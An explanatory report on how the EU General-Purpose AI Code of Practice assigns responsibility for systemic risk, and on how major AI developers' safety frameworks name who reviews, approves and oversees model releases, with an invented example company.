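# Accountability structures in AI developers' safety frameworks and the EU Code's duties on responsibility for risk

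## What does the EU Code require on responsibility for risk, and of whom?

Companies that build the most capable AI models now tend to publish a safety framework, a policy that describes how the company tests its models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks, and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, proposed the idea in 2023, and a first developer piloted such a policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published examples. Much of a typical framework concerns tests and thresholds. Some frameworks give far more detail than others on who reviews the test results, who decides whether to release the model and who is accountable for that decision.

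The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary and lets developers show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Under Commitment 8, one of ten in the Code's chapter on safety and security, signatories promise to define who manages large-scale risk at every level of the company, give those people the means to do it, and promote a healthy risk culture. A healthy risk culture is roughly one in which leaders, incentives and reporting channels encourage staff to treat risk candidly.

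### The Act behind the Code

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic done in training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this group. The independent experts who chaired the Code's drafting wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers would be covered, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years if the Commission did not change it. Their statement accompanies the full text in the *Safety & Security Chapter* hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

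Article 55 of the Act gives these providers four duties: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. It does not mention boards, executives or auditors. The closest the Act comes is recital 114, part of its explanatory preamble, which gives accountability and governance processes as an example of a risk-management policy. CSET finds the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should carry out their duties, and the Code is meant to supply the detail. In Commitment 8, the drafters set out how a company needs to organise itself to assess and mitigate its risks, which the Act leaves open.

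Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission also offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes. A developer that does not sign has the same duties under Article 55 and must persuade the Commission that its own arrangements meet them, by what the Act calls alternative adequate means. Departing from Commitment 8 does not in itself break the law, but a signatory that does so loses its easiest way to prove compliance.

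The European Commission's list of 9 September 2026 has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it is covered by Commitment 8 but not by the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list. Five months earlier the list had 28 names. Eight have since gone, none of them a large developer, and one has joined. Commitment 8 does not apply to most of the smaller signatories, because the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

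The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a provider (Article 91), and did so that same month. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92), and it can ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it takes commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount. For Commitment 8, the power to demand documents probably matters most, because testing a model doesn't show who approved it.

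### Four responsibilities and five levels

Measure 8.1, the first part of the Commitment, divides responsibility into four kinds. Oversight means watching over the company's risk processes. Ownership means managing the risks themselves, including the response to a serious incident. Support and monitoring means helping the people who manage the risks and checking on them. Assurance means telling the board whether all of this is adequate.

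Signatories spread these responsibilities over five levels of the organisation. The top level is the "management body in its supervisory function", meaning the directors who oversee management, though another suitable and independent council or board can take its place. The second is the "management body in its executive function", meaning the senior managers who run the company, and the third is the operational teams. The last two are internal assurance providers, such as an audit department, and external ones, such as third-party auditors. The Code includes both only "if available".

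The Code's vocabulary comes from European company law. Some countries have two boards, with different people supervising and managing, while others have one board that does both, and the Code's glossary covers either arrangement. Most of the relevant developers are American companies with a single board of directors and a layer of executives who mostly do not sit on it. The drafters evidently meant the executive level to include senior managers in a broad sense, since the Code's examples of people at that level include a head of product and a vice president. Read literally, though, the glossary's "corporate organ appointed pursuant to national law" might exclude a vice president for safety.

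Measure 8.1 also contains a safe harbour. A company is presumed to have met the Measure if it has four particular arrangements in place, as appropriate for the risks of its models.

| Responsibility | Arrangement that earns the presumption | Lighter terms for small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific committee at supervisory board level (such as a risk or audit committee), or one or more suitable independent bodies, oversees risk management | One director may carry the main responsibility |
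| Ownership | Executives who run research, product or other business that may produce the risk also manage the risk, and give parts of the task to operational managers | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors risk management, including risk assessments. This person must not also run the business that may produce the risk | At least one executive has the task |
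| Assurance | A particular party, such as a head of internal audit, reports to supervisory board level (or another suitable independent body) on whether risk management is adequate, with the support of an internal audit function or equivalent and of external assurance as appropriate | The directors periodically assess risk management themselves, for example by approving the company's assessment of its framework |

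Commitment 8 gives ownership of risk to people with a commercial interest in the model. These people, such as the head of research or of product, can delay a training run or pull a feature, and an owner needs that power to manage the risk. The check on their commercial interest appears under support and monitoring, where the Code says that the executive who monitors risk must not also run the business that creates it. This is the only "must" in Commitment 8, which otherwise uses "will", the softer wording of a voluntary promise.

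The lighter terms apply to small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff, and to "small mid-caps", the next size up. It is unclear how much lighter the terms are for support and monitoring. The sentence on small firms refers to one executive with the task and does not repeat the ban on that person also running the business, so a founder who heads product and monitors risk could arguably comply. Few companies that can afford to train a model above the threshold will stay small for long, but a young one might still be small when the duties first apply to it.

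### Resources and risk culture

Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to everyone who holds one of the four responsibilities. Those resources must be appropriate for the risks, and they include people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. The Measure sets no figures, such as a minimum share of staff or budget, and contains no presumption of fulfilment.

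Under Measure 8.3 signatories promote a healthy risk culture and take appropriate measures so that the people with responsibility for risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The Code gives seven examples of what a healthy culture looks like:

- leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the framework clearly to staff
- staff can communicate openly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them
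- incentives and sufficient independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework
- staff actually use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports appropriately
- the company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year and keeps the policy within easy reach, for instance on its website
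- the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities, or publishes, work-related information about systemic risk that the person has reasonable grounds to believe is true

Under the Code, retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and a hostile working environment. The EU's separate whistleblower directive still applies whatever a company does under the Code.

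### How much the wording binds

Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that under Commitment 8 signatories "must" assign the four roles and ensure adequate resources, a strong risk culture and protections for whistleblowers. The Code's text is less strict than this summary in several places, and in a couple it is stricter than it first appears.

A company with all four arrangements is presumed to have met Measure 8.1 unless something shows otherwise (the Code does not specify what would). A company with fewer, or none, may still meet the Measure if it clearly defines its responsibilities in some other way. The presumption covers only Measure 8.1. A company that has a risk committee, a chief risk officer and a head of internal audit but gives them too few staff falls short under Measure 8.2.

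The Code qualifies these duties. Companies allocate responsibilities across the five levels "as suitable" for their governance structure and organisational complexity. The four arrangements apply "as appropriate" for the risks of the company's models, and external assurance is also included "as appropriate". Several developers have unusual structures and can rely on all of these qualifiers.

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. An arrangement that suits the company but contributes little to controlling risk is therefore not appropriate in the Code's sense, and "as appropriate" can require more of a company with more dangerous models. Under the Code's recitals, signatories also accept that they will interpret all the Measures in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Reading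 the qualifiers so loosely that the Measure requires little would conflict with that recital.

The Code also defines "including" to mean that the list that follows is open-ended but its items are the minimum. Measure 8.1 uses the word for the four responsibilities and Measure 8.2 for the four kinds of resource, so signatories have to cover every item on both lists. A company that assigns oversight, ownership and monitoring but has nobody to provide assurance has therefore missed part of Measure 8.1, as well as losing the presumption.

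Measure 8.3, by contrast, lists seven "examples of indicators", the last two joined by "and/or", so no single one is compulsory. A signatory does not break the Measure merely by never surveying its staff or, on a literal reading, by not publishing its whistleblower policy. The item on retaliation is also formally an example, although a company that punishes people for reporting risks would be very unlikely to persuade the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising general-purpose models, that its culture is healthy. The binding part is the general duty to promote such a culture, which is very hard to test.

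### The three lines of defence

The Code's four responsibilities closely match the three lines of defence, a model of risk management that banks have used for about twenty years. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The first line is the business units, which make the products and manage their risks. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who support, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board on whether the other two are working. The board oversees all three lines. Ownership in the Code corresponds to the first line, support and monitoring to the second, assurance to the third, and oversight to the board.

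*The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) explains why business units are the first line of defence. Their staff handle the work every day, know where the controls are weak and can catch a problem early. But the financial crisis of 2007–09 showed the problem with relying on them, since units that took risks for profit had too little awareness of risk and control procedures. Regulators responded by pressing banks to appoint chief risk officers and set up board-level risk committees, both of which are among the Code's examples.

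Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, described how the model would work at an AI company before the Code existed. Research leads and product managers hold the lowest level of first-line responsibility, which rises through the levels above them to the executive in charge of research or product. He advises against splitting the top level between several executives, because that dilutes responsibility. The Code allows such a split, since its owners are "suitable members", in the plural. A chief risk officer leads the second line. For the third line, he thought large technology companies would need their existing internal auditors to cover AI, while research labs would mostly have to create an audit function from scratch. Judging by public documents in 2022, neither group had adopted the model.

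Schuett's main argument for it is that allocating roles systematically makes it easier to find gaps, where nobody is dealing with a risk or two teams each assume that the other is. He also argues that directors need an ally inside the company who does not answer to the executives, because directors work part-time and depend on executives for their information.

The model is popular. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% said their organisation followed it, and a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 88% did. He found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The available evidence covers only internal audit, and some of it is weak. In one small survey, of 37 audit chiefs at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited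 units, but the survey measured only perceptions. Schuett still finds the model plausible and thinks most depends on how a company implements it.

According to Schuett's summary, Arndorfer and Minto identify four weaknesses of the three lines model from past failures: the first line has an incentive to put profit first, the second line often lacks independence from the first, the second line often lacks the expertise to challenge the first, and the quality of internal audit depends on the individual auditors. Others object that several layers of control give a false sense of security because each layer trusts the others, or that the second line sees only what the first line chooses to show it. *FMSB publishes spotlight review on the three lines model*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon on a review by a financial markets standards body, credits the model with focusing attention on checks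 and balances but lists siloed knowledge, disputed accountabilities and excessive duplication among its difficulties.

Two of these criticisms carry over to AI developers with some force. Expertise is scarce, and the people who understand a new model best are probably those who built it, so a second line staffed by generalists may have little to contribute. The pressure a launch date puts on a safety team is also similar to the pressure trading profits put on a bank's risk department. The Code's separation rule addresses the second problem, and Measure 8.2, with its "access to information and knowledge", partly addresses the first.

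Arndorfer and Minto propose a fourth line, made up of supervisors and external auditors. The Code doesn't use that term, but external assurance and the AI Office's access to company documents play a similar role. *The three lines of defence*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, makes the opposite criticism, that regulators became too prescriptive about the model, leading firms to concentrate on "style rather than substance". On that view, the Code's "as suitable" is a sensible precaution. But the phrase will often make it hard for an outsider, and perhaps the AI Office too, to establish that a company has failed.

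### What outsiders can see

Measure 1.1 requires a signatory's framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk under Commitment 8. It is less certain whether the framework must also cover resources and risk culture. Measure 1.1 also calls for a high-level description of the measures for "systemic risk assessment and mitigation". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, interprets this as covering only Commitments 2 to 6, on the ground that mitigations are found in Commitments 5 and 6. But the Code's glossary also counts governance measures under Commitments 7 to 10 as mitigations. The wider reading seems better, and on that reading a framework with nothing on resources or culture is incomplete.

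The AI Office receives the most information. Signatories give it their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming the framework, which means giving it whatever internal approvals it needs (Measure 1.4). Before a model goes on the market, the AI Office normally also receives a report describing how the company decided to proceed. On request, it can see records of the key decisions in the company's risk management and the reasons for certain choices of method. Once a company has a model on the market, it reviews its framework at least every twelve months, and the review covers any instances in which the company failed to follow the framework.

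The public may see much less, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only a summarised version of the framework, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive material and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards. A company need not publish a summary if all its models count as similarly safe as, or safer than, an accepted reference model. An outsider who finds no mention of an internal auditor in a published summary therefore cannot tell whether the company has none or left it out.

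Even a full description of responsibilities would show little about whether the people named carry them out. The passage on responsibility in METR's August 2025 template follows the Code almost phrase by phrase, with square brackets for the job titles. A developer could quickly fill in the brackets and have a text that matches Measure 8.1 on every point, even if its head of internal audit had never looked at a model.

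The November version is more demanding, and a signatory that adopted it would be making commitments that outsiders could at least ask about. It requires the oversight committee to meet at least quarterly and to take serious concerns to the rest of the board without going through the chief executive. The head of internal audit is independent of the executives and reports directly to the board. The executive who monitors risk is accountable for the process running properly and may not own the risk. Much of this comes from outside the Code, including from Schuett's article, from SaferAI (which rates developers' risk management) and from SB 53, a Californian law of 2025. METR does not consider the template state of the art, does not believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels, and would not recommend it if there were no regulation.

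### An invented case

Suppose a company called Larkfield has 1,200 staff and a model over the threshold. The charter of the board's audit committee includes oversight of AI risk. The head of product, a member of the executive team, decides on launches and manages the risks of each one. The head of safety, who is not on the executive team, runs the risk assessments and reports to the head of product. Internal audit checks the accounts and expenses, and an outside firm reviews the safety framework once a year and sends its findings to the head of product.

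Larkfield's oversight arrangement is adequate, at least on paper, because a specific committee at supervisory board level has the task. Its arrangement for risk ownership is also mostly sound. The head of product runs a core business and manages its risks, as the Code envisages. But if risk also arises during research, before there is a product to launch, the head of research should own that part, and Larkfield has assigned it to nobody.

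Larkfield fails on support and monitoring. The Code's arrangement needs an executive in this role, and the only executive with any responsibility for monitoring is the head of product, who is not allowed to hold it. Larkfield could promote the head of safety to the executive team without changing her reporting line. That would meet the literal condition, because she would be an executive who does not run a risky business, and the condition does not cover who reports to whom. It would be a poor fix, though, because her pay and prospects would still depend on the person whose launches she assesses. This is close to the lack of independence that Arndorfer and Minto describe in banks. It also fits poorly with the Code's examples of a healthy risk culture, which include sufficient independence for staff who assess risk. Having her report to the chief executive, with a direct line to the audit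 committee, would be much safer.

Assurance also fails, because internal audit does not cover AI risk and the outside firm that does reports to the wrong person. This is easy to fix by sending the firm's findings to the audit committee and having someone in internal audit cover AI risk.

Until it makes these repairs, Larkfield has lost the presumption, but it has not necessarily breached Measure 8.1. It might argue that its responsibilities are clear and suit its structure, that the head of safety can stop a launch on her own authority, and that the audit committee hears from her every month. If all that were true, the AI Office might accept the argument, and it would help Larkfield to have its reasons on file. The argument is weaker on assurance, because every signatory has to define four responsibilities, and one of them is assurance to the board or a similar independent body.

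Outsiders would not see most of this. A public summary could truthfully state that Larkfield has board oversight, an executive owner for risk, a dedicated head of safety and an annual external review. The two failures are in whom the head of safety and the outside firm report to, and a summary could easily omit that.

### Who has signed, and which framework applies

As of September 2026, seven of the ten developers below had signed the whole Code or this chapter. The other three (Meta, the Abu Dhabi company G42 and the chip-maker NVIDIA) had published frameworks without signing. The dates of the latest confirmed versions for OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI come from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares the versions that applied at those companies in November 2025. The date for Anthropic's version 3.0 comes from its own policy page. Developers revise these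 documents often, so any version in the last column may be out of date.

Of the framework versions in that comparison, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's predate the Code. Meta released its revision four days after the Code came out, and Google and xAI released theirs within about ten weeks. Mistral signed the Code without having published a framework.

| Developer | Signed? | Framework on 10 July 2025 | Latest confirmed version |
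|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whole Code | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | 3.0 (in effect from 24 February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Whole Code | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Version 2 (as of November 2025) |
| Google | Whole Code | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (22 September 2025) |
| Microsoft | Whole Code | Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | No later version confirmed |
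| Amazon | Whole Code | Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | No later version confirmed |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | Draft Risk Management Framework (February 2025) | Risk Management Framework (20 August 2025) |
| Mistral | Whole Code | None published | None confirmed |
| Meta | No | Frontier AI Framework, first version (February 2025) | 1.1 (14 July 2025) |
| G42 | No | Frontier AI Safety Framework (February 2025) | No later version confirmed |
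| NVIDIA | No | Frontier AI Risk Assessment (February 2025) | No later version confirmed |

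## Who decides whether a model goes ahead?

The Code does not name anyone who must approve a model. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop a model further, put it on the market or use it only if the company has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, but the company can choose who makes that determination. Measure 8.1 comes closest to naming someone, because the research and product executives who own the risk need the power to hold back a release. This most naturally suggests that they decide, or at least that nobody decides without them. Giving the chief executive the final say would also fit, since research and product both report to that person.

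Under Measure 7.2 of the EU Code, the company must give the AI Office a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how it reached the decision, including whether outside evaluators influenced it. A good framework would state in advance who writes the assessment, who recommends, who approves, and who prevails if they disagree. Anthropic and OpenAI describe this process most fully.

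### Anthropic in July 2025

Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which was in force when the Code came out, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. It defined this as a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure that combines training computation with improvements in algorithms) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar gains. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could still order a full assessment.

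In a full assessment, staff had to build a case that the model was unlikely to reach any of the policy's thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological weapon. Staff mapped the likely threats, tested the model without the safety training that might hide what it could do, and forecast how much it might improve before the next round. The decision then took four steps:

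1. Anthropic compiled a Capability Report with the findings, the case that the thresholds were still far off, and recommendations on deployment.
2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the "ultimate determination" on whether the case held, and decided any questions about deployment.
3. They sought comments from experts inside and outside the company. On high-stakes issues they would "likely" do this before deciding. Otherwise the comments served mainly to improve the method for next time.
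4. If they decided to go ahead, they shared the decision, the report and the comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a formal role in Anthropic's governance, before moving forward.

If staff could not show that a model was below the threshold, Anthropic treated it as though it had crossed and upgraded its safeguards. This default was probably the best part of the procedure, because uncertainty led to stronger safeguards. The officer could also act alone in one situation, by limiting further training of a model just below a threshold until stronger safeguards were in place.

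These steps required two people to make the determination but had no rule for a disagreement between them. Presumably, either could block a release. But a chief executive can usually replace an officer, so the strength of the officer's veto depended on their independence. The board and the Trust learned of the decision in time to object, but they had no vote on it.

### The rewrite of 2026

Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The latest revision, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. The same two people decide, but they approve a different document, at different times and against a different standard.

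| | Version 2.2 (July 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What they approve | A Capability Report on a notably more capable model | A Risk Report on all public models and some internal ones, every three to six months |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Trust if a comparison with competitors plays a major role |
| When the board hears | Before the company moves forward | Promptly after approval |
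| Standard | The model is well below the thresholds, or has the required safeguards | The benefits justify the risks |
| Promise to delay | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Only for "highly capable" models, in two situations |

Anthropic's policy leaves a small gap because it requires the chief executive and the officer to jointly approve Risk Reports and any plans that follow from them, but not every release. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between two Risk Reports, it publishes an analysis of that model's risks. If the release was not part of those plans, however, the only sign-off in the policy is the officer's general duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions. The chief executive surely has a say in practice. For some internal models, Anthropic reviews its decision afterwards, discussing in the next Risk Report how it made the decision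 and whether it still looks reasonable.

The change of standard is more important. Anthropic previously committed to bring its models' risks down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Its Risk Reports now explain whether, and why, it believes the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It has therefore separated what it expects to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

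In an individual decision, this reasoning appears as "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's own systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers already impose. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report as well. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the reports as a way for Anthropic to signal that it finds industry-wide risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. The extra approval goes further than the 2025 steps did, but when it applies is open to interpretation. The officer decides how to interpret the policy, so one of the two people making the decision may also judge whether the argument's role was "major" enough to require the extra approval.

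Anthropic's promise to delay is much narrower than before. It covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in AI progress. It applies in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own risk reduction matches theirs.

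The most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, falls outside both. In that situation, Anthropic promises to publish its reasoning, and to get approval from the board and the Trust if it relies heavily on the competitive argument, but it does not promise to stop. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. In April 2026 it revised the text to make clearer that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company has that freedom, so outsiders can't use the statement to hold Anthropic to anything.

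People close to Anthropic disagree about how much it gave up. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic staff member Holden Karnofsky (2026) expected some readers to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic's employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. Both accounts can be true, because the old policy allowed for revision and many people still took it as a promise.

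Accountability depends partly on who can change the rules. The chief executive and the officer, who decide whether a model goes ahead, also propose changes to the policy they apply, and the board approves those changes in consultation with the Trust. The Code doesn't prevent this, and it lets a company change its framework after adopting it, but the company must log how and why it made each change.

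A signatory probably could not rely on the competitive argument under Measure 4.2. Anthropic could point out that the Measure concerns risks "stemming from the model", and that a model adds less risk if others already make the same harm possible. But the Code lets developers compare a model with an existing one only if that reference model itself meets criteria for safety, so it does not support a comparison with a careless competitor's model. A company that had reported a high absolute risk would also have trouble explaining to the AI Office why it was acceptable.

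### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic may never need to make that argument, because it no longer uses the Responsible Scaling Policy as its main document for regulators. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that law "and other regulatory requirements", and kept the older policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It includes a tiered system for rating capabilities and describes mitigations, protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the response to safety incidents.

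Anthropic's announcement names no executive, committee or legal entity as responsible for any of this. It does not mention the Code either, though "other regulatory requirements" presumably includes the AI Act. The detailed steps in the Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore not be the ones Anthropic has committed to in Europe. Finding out who owns the risk under Measure 8.1 means looking in the compliance framework, or in the fuller version that a signatory gives the AI Office, rather than in the better-known policy.

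### OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in force since April 2025, assigns advising and deciding to different people. The Future of Life Institute describes how OpenAI applied it to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Staff compiled internal and external test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body drawn from several parts of the company. The group concluded that one version of the model, GPT-5-Thinking, had reached the "High" threshold, so OpenAI needed safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk before it could deploy the model. The Preparedness team then described those safeguards in a second report, which outside testers helped to validate.

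The group makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. A board committee oversees these decisions and can reverse them. If leadership and its advisers disagree, leadership's decision stands unless the board steps in, so the people who know most about the danger have no veto. Anthropic's procedure does not settle who prevails in such a disagreement.

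In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It serves as OpenAI's safety framework under California's law and as the public summary of the framework the company maintains under the Code. Its section on responsibility for risk is less than a page long. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company, responsible for compliance with the Californian law. OpenAI Ireland Limited, the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, is responsible for compliance with the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". An appendix of the Preparedness Framework gives more detail on how OpenAI approves deployments.

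The section mentions no executive. A page later, the rules for updating the document allow several people to propose changes to the framework, including the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer and the General Counsel. None of them owns a risk under the framework, and none of these titles belongs to someone who runs research or product. The list also includes "executive leadership", without further detail.

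OpenAI describes approval in a similar way. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy it without further mitigations. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for further development and internal use, but OpenAI does not specify by whom. The Code also counts managing the response to a serious incident as part of ownership. OpenAI has a response plan and teams that investigate and contain incidents, but the summary does not identify who is in charge of the response.

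Making an Irish subsidiary responsible creates a further difficulty, because the Code places risk owners at executive level, in an organ appointed under national law. If that means the organs of OpenAI Ireland, the executives who decide on a release probably don't sit on them, and the company that answers to the AI Office isn't the one that decides. OpenAI could reply that Measure 8.1 covers "all levels of the organisation", which would include the parent company, and that signatories can allocate responsibilities to suit their structure. That seems the better reading, because otherwise any multinational could meet the Measure on paper with a small local board. Under that reading, however, the framework needs to identify an owner in the parent company.

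Outsiders can see that OpenAI wrote a document with the Code in mind and left out the part of Measure 8.1 that concerns the people who make the decision. This does not prove a breach, because a signatory may publish only a summary, and the full version may name the owners.

### Councils, leadership teams and risk owners

Google gives the decision to committees. Under version 2.0 of its framework, in force in July 2025, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" were to review and approve a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. The framework's examples were Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, which deals with the safety of very advanced AI, Google DeepMind's council for responsibility and safety more broadly, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. It introduces them with "such as" and joins them with "and/or", so it is unclear which of them must agree, or what happens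 if they disagree. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviewed how Google carried out the framework, so it could end up reviewing plans it had approved itself. Future of Life Institute compares Google's version 3.0 with the Code but takes all of these arrangements from version 2.0, so they are much better evidence for July 2025 than for today.

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework sets out clear steps for deciding whether to release a model, but does not state who is on the "leadership team" that makes the decision. A team first assesses the risk that remains after testing and mitigation. Research and product teams then review the results, joined by a multidisciplinary group as needed. Guided by the risk thresholds, the leadership team approves the release, halts it or requires more testing. The research and product teams' involvement is close to what the Code means by ownership, but they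 do not make the decision.

xAI uses the Code's vocabulary most directly and describes the least procedure. In July 2025 it had only a draft. In the framework of August 2025 it designates risk owners, who are responsible for proactively mitigating the risks it has identified. But it does not explain how it decides on a release, and it reserves the possibility that the expected benefits of a release outweigh the risks a benchmark reveals. A risk owner at xAI may have plenty of work and no say over the launch.

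Microsoft and Amazon assign the decision to senior executives. Under Microsoft's framework of February 2025, the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, decide based on a written recommendation. Under Amazon's framework, from the same month, senior leadership approves the safeguards before a model with dangerous capabilities is released. Microsoft's wording is more informative because it ties the decision to a particular job. But that job is governing AI, whereas the Code gives ownership of risk to the people who build and sell it, and "or their delegates" allows a much more junior person to decide. Mistral had not published a framework, so outsiders cannot trace its decisions.

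### Owners and operational managers

The Code's risk owners are hard to identify in most of these procedures. The developers mention chief executives, safety officers, councils and "leadership" rather than heads of research or product. A chief executive can count as an owner, but one who first learns of the risk from a finished report can do little except approve, reject or delay the model, whereas the head of research could have changed the training data months earlier.

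Anthropic's arrangement is the hardest to fit into the Code's scheme. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy's implementation, which is support and monitoring in the Code's terms, and also approves development and deployment decisions, which is closer to ownership. The Code's separation rule would not prohibit this combination, since approving a release is not the same as running research or product. But an officer who has approved a release has some stake in defending it later. The arrangement is sound if the chief executive is the owner and the officer's approval works only as a veto, which the policy could have made clear in one sentence.

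The operational managers to whom owners should delegate parts of the task are even less visible. Anthropic's subject matter experts draft the Risk Report, but that isn't the same as managing the risks. xAI's risk owners are the nearest equivalent. Companies may well have such managers without listing them in public documents, and the Code calls for this delegation only as far as a company's complexity requires. But a company with thousands of staff and several product lines needs it. Without it, a risk that appears in a single product, such as a coding tool that can act on a user's computer, reaches an executive only if somebody on the product's team decides to raise it.

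### Is it enough to name the decider?

One view is that accountability requires little more than naming the person who decides. If one executive signs, nobody can shift the blame to a committee, and a person who expects to be blamed will ask for better evidence. Schuett's warning that splitting responsibility at the top dilutes it supports this view. Someone also has to use judgement because the science is immature, and outsiders should at least know who. Anthropic, for example, writes that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. On this view, OpenAI's procedure, in which leadership plainly has the last word, is among the best, and Google's list of councils is among the worst.

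Suppose the chief executive of Larkfield, the invented company, approves a launch although three of her specialists think the tests were too short, and the model turns out to be far better at breaking into computer systems than the tests suggested. Everyone knows who decided, but if she had no standard to apply, wrote down no reasons and kept the specialists' objections within management, nobody can establish whether her decision was reasonable or reckless.

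Naming the chief executive as the decision-maker also reveals little, because chief executives can usually overrule everyone below the board whether or not a safety framework mentions it. Naming them becomes valuable when combined with a duty to explain decisions, especially those that reject advice.

The Code requires more than naming who owns a risk, which is only one of the four responsibilities it sets out. Whoever decides whether a model goes ahead must also apply criteria that the company described and justified beforehand (Measure 4.1), and the reasons go to the AI Office. However, Measure 7.2 specifically covers the influence of outside evaluators and other external actors, and does not mention internal advisers. If OpenAI's leadership overruled the Safety Advisory Group, an honest description of how it made the decision would include that, but a thin one might not. The AI Office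 would then have to know to ask for the company's records.

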